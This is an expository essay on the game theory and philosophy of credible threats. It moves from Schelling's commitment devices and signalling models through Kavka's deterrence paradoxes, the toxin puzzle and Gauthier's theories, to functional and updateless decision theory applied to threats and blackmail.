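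A threatener also has to commit himself before the other side chooses, and the other side has to learn of the commitment in time. Schelling discusses Japanese railway workers who went on strike in 1957 and sat down on the tracks. A driver could respond by setting his train to move slowly forward and climbing down in full view, so that he could no longer stop it. The strikers could forestall him by locking themselves to the tracks and throwing away the key, but they would have to convince him of this before he left the cab. If they locked themselves to the tracks too late, or he did not know they had done so, neither side could prevent the deaths.

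Announcing a commitment may not be enough, because the target needs evidence that it exists. As Schelling puts it, a man can show that he has a loaded gun but cannot prove it just by saying so.

### After the threat has failed

Once the target has offended, the commitment has lost its purpose, and both sides would gain from cancelling it. With the deposit of 5, the threatener would spend 3 on punishing the target, who would lose 10. Both would be better off if the third party returned the deposit without the punishment. The third party gets nothing if the threatener punishes, so even a small payment might persuade it to agree. A target who foresees this deal has reason to doubt the threat from the start, despite the deposit. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, mention that contracts a firm might use to make its managers fight competitors have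 the same weakness, because the parties can usually renegotiate them.

A threat backed by the threatener's reputation is harder to cancel, because the threatener has to find an excuse that its audience will accept. Schelling points out that the two sides may fail to cooperate even on finding an excuse, since different ways out leave them with different gains and losses. Vagueness in the original threat makes an excuse easier to find, and the target can see that in advance. In 1950 the American agency running the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. It had not fixed the baseline amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had rewarded or penalised anyone. Schelling therefore recommends attaching a threat to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it.

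### Anger as a commitment

A person who wants revenge is harder to negotiate with. Schelling noted that a threatener might pretend to want revenge badly enough to ignore its own losses, but he thought this option was probably most available to people who really are vengeful. The economists Jack Hirshleifer, in 1987, and Robert Frank, in his 1988 book *Passions within Reason*, developed the idea that emotions can serve as commitments. An angry person retaliates without working out whether it is worth it. If others know this about him, they will avoid provoking him, and he may gain overall from a temper that harms him whenever he acts on it. He doesn't need to arrange anything beforehand, because he already has the temper when others decide whether to provoke him.

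A commitment to punish deters only if the target knows about it. Schelling illustrates this with Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a maker of explosives walks safely past the London police with a bomb in his jacket that could kill everyone nearby. The man explains that he is safe because the police believe he would set it off, and that carrying the bomb alone would not protect him.

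However, people can fake anger. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev angrily told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated the last word in chorus. Schelling took Khrushchev's later desk-thumping at the United Nations as evidence that high-ranking Russians knew how to put on a performance. If a calm threatener can imitate rage perfectly without giving anything up, the target learns nothing from the display and falls back on its earlier estimate of how likely the threatener is to be truly vengeful.

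Frank answered that some signs of emotion, such as certain facial expressions, are hard to produce at will. This makes anger more convincing between people who can watch each other closely, but it does little to help a government or anyone who threatens in writing.

### Commitments that the target may misread

Even a genuine commitment can lose its value if the target sometimes misreads the evidence for it. The economist Kyle Bagwell showed this in 1995 for games without uncertainty about payoffs. In the worked example, suppose the threatener must pay a fee of 0.1 to arrange its deposit of 5, and the target receives a report, wrong one time in a hundred, on whether the deposit exists.

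If the target were certain that the threatener would make the deposit, it would dismiss any report to the contrary as a mistake and obey. The threatener could then save the fee by making no deposit, so the target's certainty would be misplaced. If the target is instead certain that there will be no deposit, it dismisses any report of one and offends. The threatener then has no reason to pay the fee, so the target is right. The threatener loses 6, the same as if it could not bind itself.

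Adolph and Wolfstetter find a similar problem in the chain store game. They replace Kreps and Wilson's tough chain with one that loses by fighting but can bind itself in advance to a plan for every town. Entrants see a slightly unreliable signal of the plan. An ordinary chain can announce the same plan at no cost, so the signal doesn't help entrants tell which kind of chain they face.

In the last town where the bound chain plans to fight, an ordinary chain would give way, because fighting there could not keep out any later competitor. Until then, the ordinary chain would have copied the bound chain exactly, so the entrant in that town still has only its original, small suspicion that it faces a bound chain, and it enters. A chain that foresaw this would not have planned that fight. The same reasoning rules out any plan with a fight in it, so every competitor enters and the chain never fights,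 as in Selten's original game.

This argument applies only to a chain that chooses its commitment. Kreps and Wilson's result still holds for a chain that simply gains by fighting, because it has no such choice to reconsider. A punisher's bad temper may therefore deter people more reliably than a contract, if they have some reason to suspect it.

The main reply to Bagwell is that players may choose at random. He noted that this allows other equilibria, one of which preserves the value of commitment. In the worked example, the threatener makes the deposit about 98.5 percent of the time. If the target receives a report of no deposit, there is still a 40 percent chance that the deposit exists, which leaves the target indifferent between obeying and offending. The target offends after about 1.7 percent of such reports, just often enough to make the fee worth paying. The threatener loses only about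 0.1 on average.

In 1994, Sjaak Hurkens and Eric van Damme proposed a rule for choosing between equilibria, and it selects the one in which commitment keeps its value. Adolph and Wolfstetter, who exclude random plans from their own model, consider the rule unusual. It rejects an equilibrium in which each player would lose by changing strategy, in favour of one in which players are indifferent. But the rejected equilibrium requires the target to ignore evidence that is right 99 times out of 100, which is about as hard to believe as Selten's entrant ignoring 15 price wars in a row. The result seems to show what follows when a target is completely certain beforehand, more than it shows that commitment is weak.

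### Paying to show resolve

A threatener that would punish might try to prove it by spending money that a bluffer would not spend. This fails if the threatener would punish only because it likes revenge. In the worked example, a threatener that values revenge at 4 loses 5 when the target offends, while a calm one loses 6. The calm threatener would therefore pay more to seem vengeful than the vengeful one would.

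Spending can work if a resolute threatener also has more to gain from deterrence than an irresolute one. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) analyses a state that holds something a challenger wants. The state will fight an attack if it values the thing highly and back down if it does not, but the challenger does not know how highly the state values it. The state can "burn money", for example on military exercises, or it can create an audience cost, a loss it will suffer only if it is attacked and backs down. An audience cost works like the deposit, and the state does not incur it if deterrence succeeds.

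Ordinarily, a resolute state that burns money has to spend enough to discourage an irresolute one from copying it. Sawada and colleagues consider a state that can commit to a spending rule before it knows how much it will value the disputed object. The rule fixes how much the state will spend in each case but leaves it free to fight or back down. Because an irresolute state bound by the rule cannot copy a resolute one, the smallest noticeable expense is enough to tell them apart. If the state is more likely than not to be resolute, the cheapest rule is to spend only when irresolute, so that spending signals weakness instead of resolve.

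In their model, a large enough audience cost still serves the state better than any such rule. It either keeps an irresolute state from bluffing or forces it to fight, and in the second case war becomes more likely because some challengers will attack anyway. If the state can create only small audience costs, the rule serves it better and makes war less likely. Small audience costs let irresolute states bluff, so challengers test threats and sometimes end up fighting a resolute state.

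Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated systems could enforce the spending rule. They cite American alert levels, which link threats to prepared responses, as a partial precedent. The rule needs strong enforcement because a state that turns out to be irresolute would rather hide it. They leave to later research the case where the state can change its plan after learning how much it values what it is defending.

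## Philosophers on whether useless retaliation can be rational

Deposits, hired agents and bad tempers all make a threat credible by changing what the threatener will want, or be able to do, after an offence. It would be simpler if the threatener could decide beforehand to punish and stick to the decision. It would then have a conditional intention, an intention to act if some event occurs. Since the 1960s philosophers have argued about whether a rational person can have such an intention when carrying it out would do no good, and whether they should act on it if the event occurs. Much of the argument began with nuclear weapons.

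### An intention that is right to form and wrong to carry out

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can protect itself from nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent civilians, set back the recovery of the whole world and perhaps add enough fallout to wipe out humanity. He calls this a special deterrent situation. A defender is in one if it reasonably and correctly believes that:

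- it probably has to intend to harm innocent people in response if it is to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence;
- this intention would very likely deter the offence;
- the offence and the response would each do very great harm, and the response would do roughly as much as the offence or less;
- if the offence happened anyway, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to respond.

The first condition rules out bluffing, the obvious solution, because it requires that the opponent would probably see through a bluff. The defender may be a poor liar, or the opponent may know the defender too well to be fooled. A government that decides collectively may be unable to keep its real plans secret. Kavka accepts that bluffing will usually be worth trying, and that special deterrent situations will therefore be rare. He thinks they still matter, because some widely accepted moral principles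 hold only if such situations never arise.

His first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. The fourth condition makes carrying it out wrong. To show that forming it is right, he assumes that when a disaster threatens, people should do whatever has the best expected results. He limits this to cases where others would otherwise suffer serious injustice and the act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Forming the intention qualifies because it will very likely prevent both the offence and the retaliation.

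This contradicts the principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong, which most people would accept. If a man sets out to commit murder and his victim dies of a heart attack first, we think him as bad as a murderer. The same goes for a man who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult, even if the neighbour stays polite. Kavka answers that we normally judge an intention by the act because the act is the only important thing that comes of it. A deterrent intention affects other people whether or not the act follows, and if it works as the defender hopes, the act never happens. The defender may also have no desire to retaliate.

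The second paradox is that a rational and morally good defender may be unable to form the intention to retaliate. A defender that doesn't treat the conclusive moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive isn't good, and one that does but is still disposed to retaliate isn't rational. A rational and good defender can pledge to retaliate, but that is only trying to form the intention. A vengeful defender can form it without this difficulty, so in some situations a good person's goodness prevents him from doing the right thing, while a bad person can do it.

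That leads to the third paradox, that it can be right for a good person to corrupt himself deliberately. A threatener can hand the decision to retaliate to a vengeful agent or an automatic machine, and Kavka points out that the agent can be the threatener's own future self. The defender might try to re-educate himself to care more about retribution than about innocent lives, much as a lazy student enrols at a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. A good person will probably fail at this and might do better to bluff, but he can do both, and keep bluffing if the re-education fails. Conversely, someone who is already vengeful enough to deter a disaster would do wrong to reform.

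These arguments don't justify an extortionist, because Kavka's assumption applies only when the threat protects people from serious injustice. But an extortionist may face the same obstacle to forming the intention, because part of that obstacle isn't moral.

### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 Kavka published a puzzle that doesn't involve morality. In the version in Levy's *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009), a trustworthy billionaire offers you a million dollars if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of pain but no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention tonight, and the billionaire will pay you tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

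Kavka argued that you could not win the money, although most people first think that they could intend almost anything for a million dollars. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will make no difference. You therefore know tonight that you will have no good reason to drink it and a strong reason not to. Nobody can intend to do what they believe they will have no good reason to do and a strong reason not to do, so you can't form the intention, and the scanner won't detect one.

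In the comparison with deterrence, the scanner stands for an opponent who can recognise a bluff, the money for the benefit of deterring him, and the toxin for the retaliation. The million dollars is a reason to want the intention but not to drink. Levy agrees that forming the intention would be rational, in the sense that it would be beneficial, but adds that this does not show that anyone can form it.

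One flaw in the comparison is that a deterrent threat that works never has to be carried out, whereas someone who wins the million will still have to decide the next day whether to drink the toxin. That person can drink it and still be glad to have made the plan, because it won the money, but someone whose threat has failed has gained nothing by making it.

### Three verdicts on the intention and the act

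Anthony Kenny, a British philosopher, argued in 1965 that nuclear deterrence is immoral because it involves a conditional intention to kill innocent people. If he is right, there is no paradox, because both the retaliation and the intention are wrong. Kavka replies that Kenny relies on the principle about wrongful intentions in the kind of case where it is most doubtful. Kenny's position is consistent, but it requires the defender to allow a catastrophe that could have been prevented by an intention that would probably have harmed nobody. His argument also applies only to threats that would be wrong to carry out. If the punishment would be deserved but useless, as it may be in the worked example, the argument gives the threatener no reason to avoid intending it.

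The American philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, agreed with Kavka that it can be right to form the intention and wrong to fulfil it. He saw no contradiction, because forming the intention and retaliating are two different acts, though the first may cause the second if deterrence fails. In his view, an officer who has made himself ready to retaliate has done his best to protect his country but is also prepared to massacre the innocent, which makes him "benefactor and fiend in one". Lewis thought that only a believer in a last judgement needs a single verdict on such a man. He also doubted that real nuclear deterrence was paradoxical, because no commander could ever know that retaliation would achieve nothing.

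David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is also rational to carry it out. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs Gauthier's reasoning. For Gauthier, forming the intention is rational because it gives the best expected result. Since nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, retaliating must be rational too, even though it only makes things worse. Kavka agreed that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, but he took it as obvious that useless retaliation is irrational, and concluded that a rational person can't intend it. Lewis avoided both conclusions by allowing that it can be rational to commit oneself to irrational behaviour.

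On Gauthier's account, a rational person adopts whichever disposition has the best expected results and then acts on it, even when the particular act has bad results. This looks like wishful thinking, since retaliation doesn't become rational just because that would help the defender. As MacIntosh explains, Gauthier can answer that what is rational, unlike what is true, may depend on what serves a person's aims.

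Mark Vorobej objected in 1986 that, by this standard, a disposition to retaliate has the best expected results before the attack, but a disposition not to retaliate has the best expected results afterwards. Someone who follows the standard will therefore change his disposition once the attack has happened, and because he can foresee this, he can't form the intention to retaliate in the first place. Gauthier's defence was that the defender had already taken into account the possibility that deterrence might fail, so considering it again would be double counting. MacIntosh sides with Vorobej, because the defender could originally weigh the chance of deterring the attack against the harm of retaliating, and after the attack only the harm is left.

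If the defender cannot change the disposition after adopting it, the retaliation will happen, but it is hard to call it a choice made after the attack. MacIntosh compares this to a man who puts slow-acting poison in someone's soup and repents once the victim has drunk it. He killed freely, but he made that choice before the victim drank the soup. Such a disposition works like an automatic retaliation system. It may deter very well, but it is another way of removing the option not to punish, so we cannot learn from it whether someone who still has that option should punish.

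### Why a failed threat differs from an honoured assurance

Ten years later Gauthier withdrew his defence of threats but kept a similar defence of assurances, meaning sincere statements that one will do something for someone else. In *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994), he imagines two farmers whose crops will be ready a week apart. Each would do better if they harvested together. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he gains nothing by helping in return. If he always decides by what he can gain from then on, the neighbour will see this and refuse to help, and both will harvest alone.

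Gauthier proposes that someone should carry out a commitment if doing so will leave him better off than he would have been had he made none. Otherwise, the commitment was foolish, and he should do whatever is now best for him. The table applies this test to the farmer, using payoffs from one of Gauthier's examples, and to the threatener in the worked example.

| Commitment | If it had made none | If it carries it out | If it goes back on it |
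|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer's assurance, after the neighbour has helped | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Threatener's threat, after the target has offended | −6 | −9 | −6 |

Both would do better by breaking their commitments. But the farmer gets 8 by keeping his word, more than the 5 he would have had without giving it, so he should help. The threatener gets −9 by punishing, less than the −6 it would have had without the threat, so it should not punish. The same holds for almost any threat that the threatener would lose by carrying out.

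Gauthier compares keeping a commitment with never having made it, which is odd because a person who has made a commitment can't go back and undo it. He defends the comparison by asking which way of making decisions will make a person's life go best, counting both the acts it leads to and the acts it makes possible. A farmer who would return a favour can sincerely say so, and this gets him help with his harvest. When he keeps his word, his plan has worked as he hoped. Someone who must decide whether to carry out a threat has learned that it failed to deter. On Gauthier's view, making the threat was therefore a mistake, however good the odds looked, and punishing would mean ignoring that mistake.

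By the same test, Gauthier thinks you should drink the toxin, since you will be better off with the money and a day's illness than with neither. He imagines that you could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin at eight in the morning. If the donor accepted this as proof of your intention, a million dollars would surely be worth the bad night. Simply making up your mind to drink would win the money without the bad night, so he thinks it must be rational too. His opponents agree that it would pay to make up your mind, but they doubt that you can, and they see no reason to drink once you have been paid.

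Levy accepts that intending to drink and then drinking is a better course of action than doing neither. But Gauthier reaches that conclusion by comparing their outcomes. If we judge courses of action that way, we should presumably judge acts the same way, and not drinking has a better outcome than drinking. People may do better overall by sticking to good plans even if some of those plans include irrational acts. Gauthier therefore needs a further reason to think that a rational course makes each of its parts rational. Levy finds none in his work, and the claim would not be true just because believing it was beneficial.

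Gauthier points out that nobody can plan to form the intention, collect the money and then not drink, even if that might seem best, because someone who plans not to drink does not intend to drink. That seems right, but it only explains why you can't plan to change your mind. It gives you no reason to drink once you have sincerely intended to and the money is in the bank.

Vorobej's objection also applies to assurances. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that once the neighbour has helped, the farmer, whose desires have not changed, would best satisfy them by switching to a way of making decisions that lets him break his word. If this objection refutes Gauthier's earlier defence of threats, it seems to refute his later defence of assurances too.

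### Threats made as part of a policy

Gauthier's new test also rules out some useful assurances. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the farmer will get 8 from exchanging help and a 20 percent chance that he will get nothing. His average is 6.4, more than the 5 he gets from working alone. But if he is unlucky, keeping his word will leave him worse off than if he had never given it, so he can't sincerely promise to help whatever happens. He could promise to help on the condition that he is lucky, but the neighbour would then expect 8 on average, compared with 9 from working alone, and would refuse.

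Gauthier tries to recover such cases by applying the test to policies. A firm may lose by retaliating against one competitor that cuts its prices, and still be better off than if it had never had a policy of retaliating. Some threats also pass the test this way. Suppose the threatener in the worked example has a policy of threatening everyone and faces two targets, one of whom is deterred while the other offends. Punishing the offender passes the test, because the threatener ends with −9, whereas without the policy both targets would have offended and it would have ended with −12.

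Gauthier's test differs from the reputation models because the benefits can lie entirely in the past. Suppose Selten's chain store has kept 19 competitors out by its policy of fighting, and the twentieth enters. If the chain fights, it ends with 95, compared with 40 if it had never had the policy. By Gauthier's test it should fight, even though there is nobody left to deter. The last competitor could foresee this, so the backward induction would never begin. But Levy's objection applies here too, because the chain has already earned the 95 and would end with 97 if it accommodated the last entrant.

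Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on the threatener if they failed. No benefits from the rest of the policy could make up for carrying one out, so a rational person can't sincerely make one, however unlikely it is to fail. He also suggests that fully rational people may not threaten each other at all, because the rational response to a policy of making threats may be a policy of resisting them.

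The ban on apocalyptic threats can leave a country much worse off. Suppose a country would lose 100 in an attack that is certain unless it threatens to retaliate. The threat would reduce the chance of an attack to 1 percent, but the country would lose a further 1,000 if it retaliated. Its expected loss is 100 without the threat and 11 with it. If the threat failed, however, retaliating would leave the country with a loss of 1,100 instead of 100, so by Gauthier's test it could not sincerely make the threat. MacIntosh objects that the ban protects people from a very unlikely disaster by exposing them to a certain one. Gauthier had admitted the loss, but he thought it worse to call someone rational who knowingly carries on towards disaster because the plan once looked good.

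### Changing what the threatener wants

In his 1991 paper, MacIntosh proposed a way to make retaliation rational while keeping the ordinary rule that people should do what best serves their preferences at the time. The defender begins by wanting as little harm as possible. That aim gives it a reason to deliberately acquire what is in effect a retributive motive. It would still want as little harm as possible unless someone attacked it, in which case it would want above all to retaliate. Retaliating after an attack would therefore best serve its preferences, and it would have no reason to change them back because it would no longer have the preference that made changing back attractive.

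Lewis had already considered a similar idea. In his view an intention is some combination of belief and desire, so implanting an intention to retaliate would require implanting a desire that could motivate it. Acting on the intention would satisfy that desire but might frustrate almost everything else the person wanted, and so be irrational overall. MacIntosh replies that the defender must revise its whole ranking of outcomes, so that after an attack nothing else it wants outweighs retaliation.

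This has some strange consequences. Suppose someone offers you a thing you badly want, but only if you come to want very badly not to have it. MacIntosh thinks you should change your preference, provided you originally wanted to have the thing rather than to enjoy having it. He compares this to making a will, which is rational even though you won't be there to see your family inherit.

A bigger difficulty is that the proposal shows what would be rational after the change but not how to bring it about. Few people can change what they want most just by deciding to, and a slower method such as re-education may fail. The change that MacIntosh says rationality requires is also very close to what Kavka called self-corruption.

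### What the target should expect

If Kenny is right, a morally good threatener will never intend to do useless harm to innocent people, so any threat it makes to do so is a bluff. This doesn't help us predict what a bad threatener will do.

Kavka, Lewis and Levy would expect a threatener that is still rational after the offence not to punish if punishing would serve no further purpose. The target should then put the chance of punishment close to zero, unless it has evidence that the threatener is vengeful, has made itself vengeful or has handed over the decision. If MacIntosh is right, a rational threatener that needs a vengeful preference and can acquire one will do so before making the threat. The target therefore has to judge whether the threatener can change itself in this way.

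A threatener that followed Gauthier's 1984 theory would punish whenever it could have expected to benefit from the threat at the time it was made. One that followed his 1994 theory would not carry out an isolated threat, but would punish as part of a policy that had left it better off overall. The target would therefore need to know how many others the policy had deterred and how much punishing would harm the threatener. Functional and updateless decision theory also assess policies instead of single acts, and can likewise recommend an act that harms the agent when the time comes.

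Kavka's opponent can tell a real intention from a pretended one. Most targets can't, so they have to infer what the threatener will do from what they know about it. Knowing that it is rational isn't enough, because philosophers disagree about what rationality requires. A threatener that would not punish has good reason to claim that it holds Gauthier's earlier view, and it loses nothing by doing so. Even a sincere threatener may later change its mind, as Gauthier did after defending that view more than once in print.

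## Decision theories that choose policies instead of single acts

An agent that follows causal decision theory takes the past as fixed and chooses the act with the best effects. It never carries out a threat when punishing would harm its own interests and bring no later benefit. Once the target has offended, punishing cannot change the threat, what the target thought of it or the offence, so it would only add to the agent's losses.

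The same agent would gladly make the deposit of 5 before the offence, but without a binding device it will not act as if it were bound. Since 2009 several writers, many of them interested in designing an AI that makes good decisions, have proposed theories under which an agent needs no such device.

### Two copies of one program

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) introduce functional decision theory with a prisoner's dilemma between two agents who reason in exactly the same way. Suppose they are two copies of one program, running in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

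A causal agent reasons that its choice cannot affect what happens in the other room. It gets an extra $1,000 by defecting whatever the other copy does, so it defects. The other copy reasons the same way, and each ends up with $1,000.

But two copies of one program, given the same input, produce the same output unless one of them malfunctions. The outcomes in which only one copy defects will therefore not happen, so the choice is between $1,000,000 each and $1,000 each. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but it would be odd to imagine one showing a different sum while the other still showed 7336. An agent following functional decision theory asks which output of its own decision procedure would have the best results, counting every place where that procedure runs, and so it cooperates here.

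The theory resembles two older ones. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (2010) treats copies the same way, but the agent first takes into account everything it has observed. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent picks a policy, a rule that assigns an act to each thing it might observe. It picks the policy that looks best before it has observed anything, and then sticks to it. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, a 2020 paper, describes updateless agents as making the choices their past selves would have agreed to commit to. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer that the agent choose a policy. Their paper mostly compares acts, for simplicity, and they think the difference matters only when there are several agents, as there are in any threat.

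A good prediction can serve as the second copy. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expects the agent to leave behind a further $1,000 that is in plain view, and leaves the box empty otherwise. She has gone by the time the agent chooses. A causal agent takes both the box and the $1,000 and usually finds the box empty, while a functional agent takes only the box and usually gets the million.

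*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives the condition under which agents who leave the $1,000 do better on average. The probability that the predictor expects greed must be more than 0.1 percentage points higher for agents who take the money than for agents who leave it. The same condition applies to deterrence, with the $1,000 as the gain from offending and the missing million as the punishment, except that here the punishment comes before the offence.

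Causal decision theory still has defenders. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that a rational agent takes the $1,000 in versions of Newcomb's problem that someone could actually set up, and that the causal theory is also right about the prisoner's dilemma.

### Punishing because it pays to be a punisher

Suppose the threatener in the worked example chooses a policy, and the target predicts that policy accurately. The target behaves if it expects punishment and offends if it does not. A policy of punishing every offence then gives the threatener 0, and never punishing gives it −6. The threatener therefore adopts the policy of punishing, without needing a deposit or a hired agent.

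If the target predicts wrongly with probability e, a threatener that punishes offences suffers one with probability e and loses 9e on average. A threatener that never punishes suffers an offence with probability 1 − e and loses 6(1 − e) on average. Punishing is the better policy whenever e is below 40 percent. With an error rate of 1 percent, the average loss is 0.09 for the threatener that punishes and 5.94 for the one that never does.

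Now suppose the one-in-a-hundred mistake has happened. The target has offended, punishing will leave the punisher worse off by a further 3, and no later target will hear of it. A causal agent would not punish. A policy-choosing agent would, because its policy was the best one before the offence and it does not reconsider it afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares present it as a virtue that functional agents act as they would have wanted to commit themselves to act. Their examples are agents who repay a rescuer or resist blackmail, but a threatener would also have wanted to commit itself to carrying out its threat. The result is close to the view Gauthier held in 1984 and later gave up.

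The policy of punishing benefits the threatener only because the target's choice depends on it. Some targets cannot predict the threatener, or would offend regardless, and punishing them lowers the threatener's payoff from −6 to −9 without deterring them. A policy-choosing threatener that can recognise such targets does not punish them. If it cannot tell them from accurate predictors, it should punish every offender as long as such targets make up less than two thirds of the total, the same limit as for the deposit.

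### Refusing because it pays to be a refuser

The same reasoning can help the target. Suppose the target chooses a policy, and a causal threatener predicts it before deciding whether to make the deposit of 5. If the target would obey a bound threatener, the threatener binds itself, and the target behaves and gets 0. If the target would offend no matter what, the threatener expects −9 with the deposit and −6 without it, so it makes no deposit, and the target offends and gets 4.

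Refusal is therefore the better policy, and it remains better as long as the threatener's error rate, e, is below about 29 percent. A target that refuses averages 4 − 10e, because it is punished whenever the threatener mistakenly expects obedience. A target that obeys only bound threateners averages 4e, because it offends without being punished whenever the threatener mistakenly expects refusal.

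Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case like this, which they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would do $1,000,000 of damage to her victim and the same to herself. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A causal agent who gets the blackmail letter would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, so it pays. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she has reason to send the letter. A functional agent would refuse to pay, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends it the letter.

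If the blackmailer mistakenly targets a refuser 0.09 percent of the time, refusing loses $900 on average and paying loses $1,000, so a functional agent still refuses, even with the letter in its hand. The two policies break even at an error rate of 0.1 percent. (The paper has the agent paying at 0.011 percent, which must be a slip, since refusing would then lose only $110.)

Refusing to pay in their other blackmail case does not require a new theory. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and infallible predictor then sends a letter saying that he wrote only because either the house is sound and the owner will pay him $1,000, or it has termites and the owner will not pay. An agent that chooses the act that would be the best news will pay, because paying would prove that the house is sound. Causal and functional agents both refuse, because paying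 has no effect on whether the house has termites.

Refusing does not help against a warning. If punishing lets the threatener recover goods worth 5, it will punish refusal regardless of what it predicts about the target. A policy of refusal would therefore get the target −6 every time, so a target that chooses policies obeys. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* makes a similar distinction in bargaining between an opponent whose harmful move is its own best response and one who makes the move only because it knows you will give in.

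This reasoning applies whether or not the refuser is in the right. The refuser is a victim in mechanical blackmail, but in the worked example it is the offender, and its policy lets it go on harming the threatener.

### Whose policy is fixed first

These calculations reach opposite results because each lets one side choose a policy and makes the other adapt to it. If both sides choose policies, the payoffs are as follows, with the threatener's first:

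| | Target obeys if it expects punishment | Target offends regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener punishes every offence | 0, 0 | −9, −6 |
| Threatener never punishes | −6, +4 | −6, +4 |

Two outcomes in the table, successful deterrence and unpunished offending, are the game's Nash equilibria. The side that settles on its policy first and makes it known gets the equilibrium it prefers. If each side settles on its favourite policy without regard to the other, they get −9 and −6, the worst outcome for both.

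Accurate prediction does not decide between them. In both calculations the predictor did worse, because it adapted to a policy that did not adapt to it. If both sides try to predict each other, each must know what the other will do before it can decide what to do.

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* gives an extreme example: a player must divide $10 with a rock that has "$9" painted on it. The player treats the $9 as fixed and asks for the remaining $1, so the rock gets more than the player does. One remedy is to accept an unfair demand only some of the time, so that whoever makes it gets slightly less on average than the fair share of $5.

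In the worked example, the target could obey a bound threatener slightly less than one time in three. The threatener would then lose slightly more than 6 on average by binding itself, so it would have no reason to. If a stubborn threatener bound itself anyway, the target would lose about 4 on average, compared with 6 if it always refused. One commenter doubts that even this rule, combined with updateless reasoning, would prevent threats. The doubt seems justified, since the rule discourages only threateners who adapt to the target's policy.

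### Objections from the person holding the letter

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), another account of the theory, later appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) describes a case in which you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting people but not infallible, and you will never be in such a situation again. An agent who follows functional decision theory refuses to pay, because people who refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz calls this insane, because you have already received the demand and can no longer avoid it.

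He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises, but he disputes that functional agents do better. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better. Functional agents do better only if one also counts the blackmail they never face, and even that depends on their surroundings, since somebody might punish anyone who follows the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares had replied to this last point in advance. They call a problem unfair if it penalises agents for how they decide instead of what they do, and they claim that their theory does best in fair problems. They concede that they have no formal definition of fairness.

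Schwarz would get the benefits of refusal by changing what the agent wants. An agent who follows causal decision theory but has enough pride would rather ruin himself and the blackmailer than pay, so a blackmailer who knows this leaves him alone. The same bad temper that made a threatener credible can therefore protect a target.

MacAskill (2019) gives a starker case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and taking the right one costs $100. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. If she had predicted left, she would have put no bomb in it. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. An agent that follows functional decision theory takes the left box and burns to death. Before the prediction, a policy of taking the left box would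 have saved $100 at a negligible risk of death, but once the agent sees the bomb, following that policy means certain death. MacAskill holds that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one, a principle that a threatener also breaks if it punishes after its threat has failed.

Abram Demski, who works on these theories, suggested to MacAskill that agents should judge acts by their expected value, using the probabilities they held before observing anything. MacAskill objected that someone who expected to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, but tasted both and preferred the hummus, could still have to eat the avocado because it has the higher expected value by his original probabilities. A commenter on the post replied that he should eat the hummus, because the policy of eating whichever sandwich he turns out to prefer does best by those same probabilities.

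According to the same reply, anyone who describes a problem like the bomb should specify how agents come to face it, and should judge them across all the ways things could have gone. This makes the standard clear, at least for problems with a single player, but it doesn't give a person looking at the bomb a reason to care about that standard. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse and proposes treating these theories as theories about commitment.

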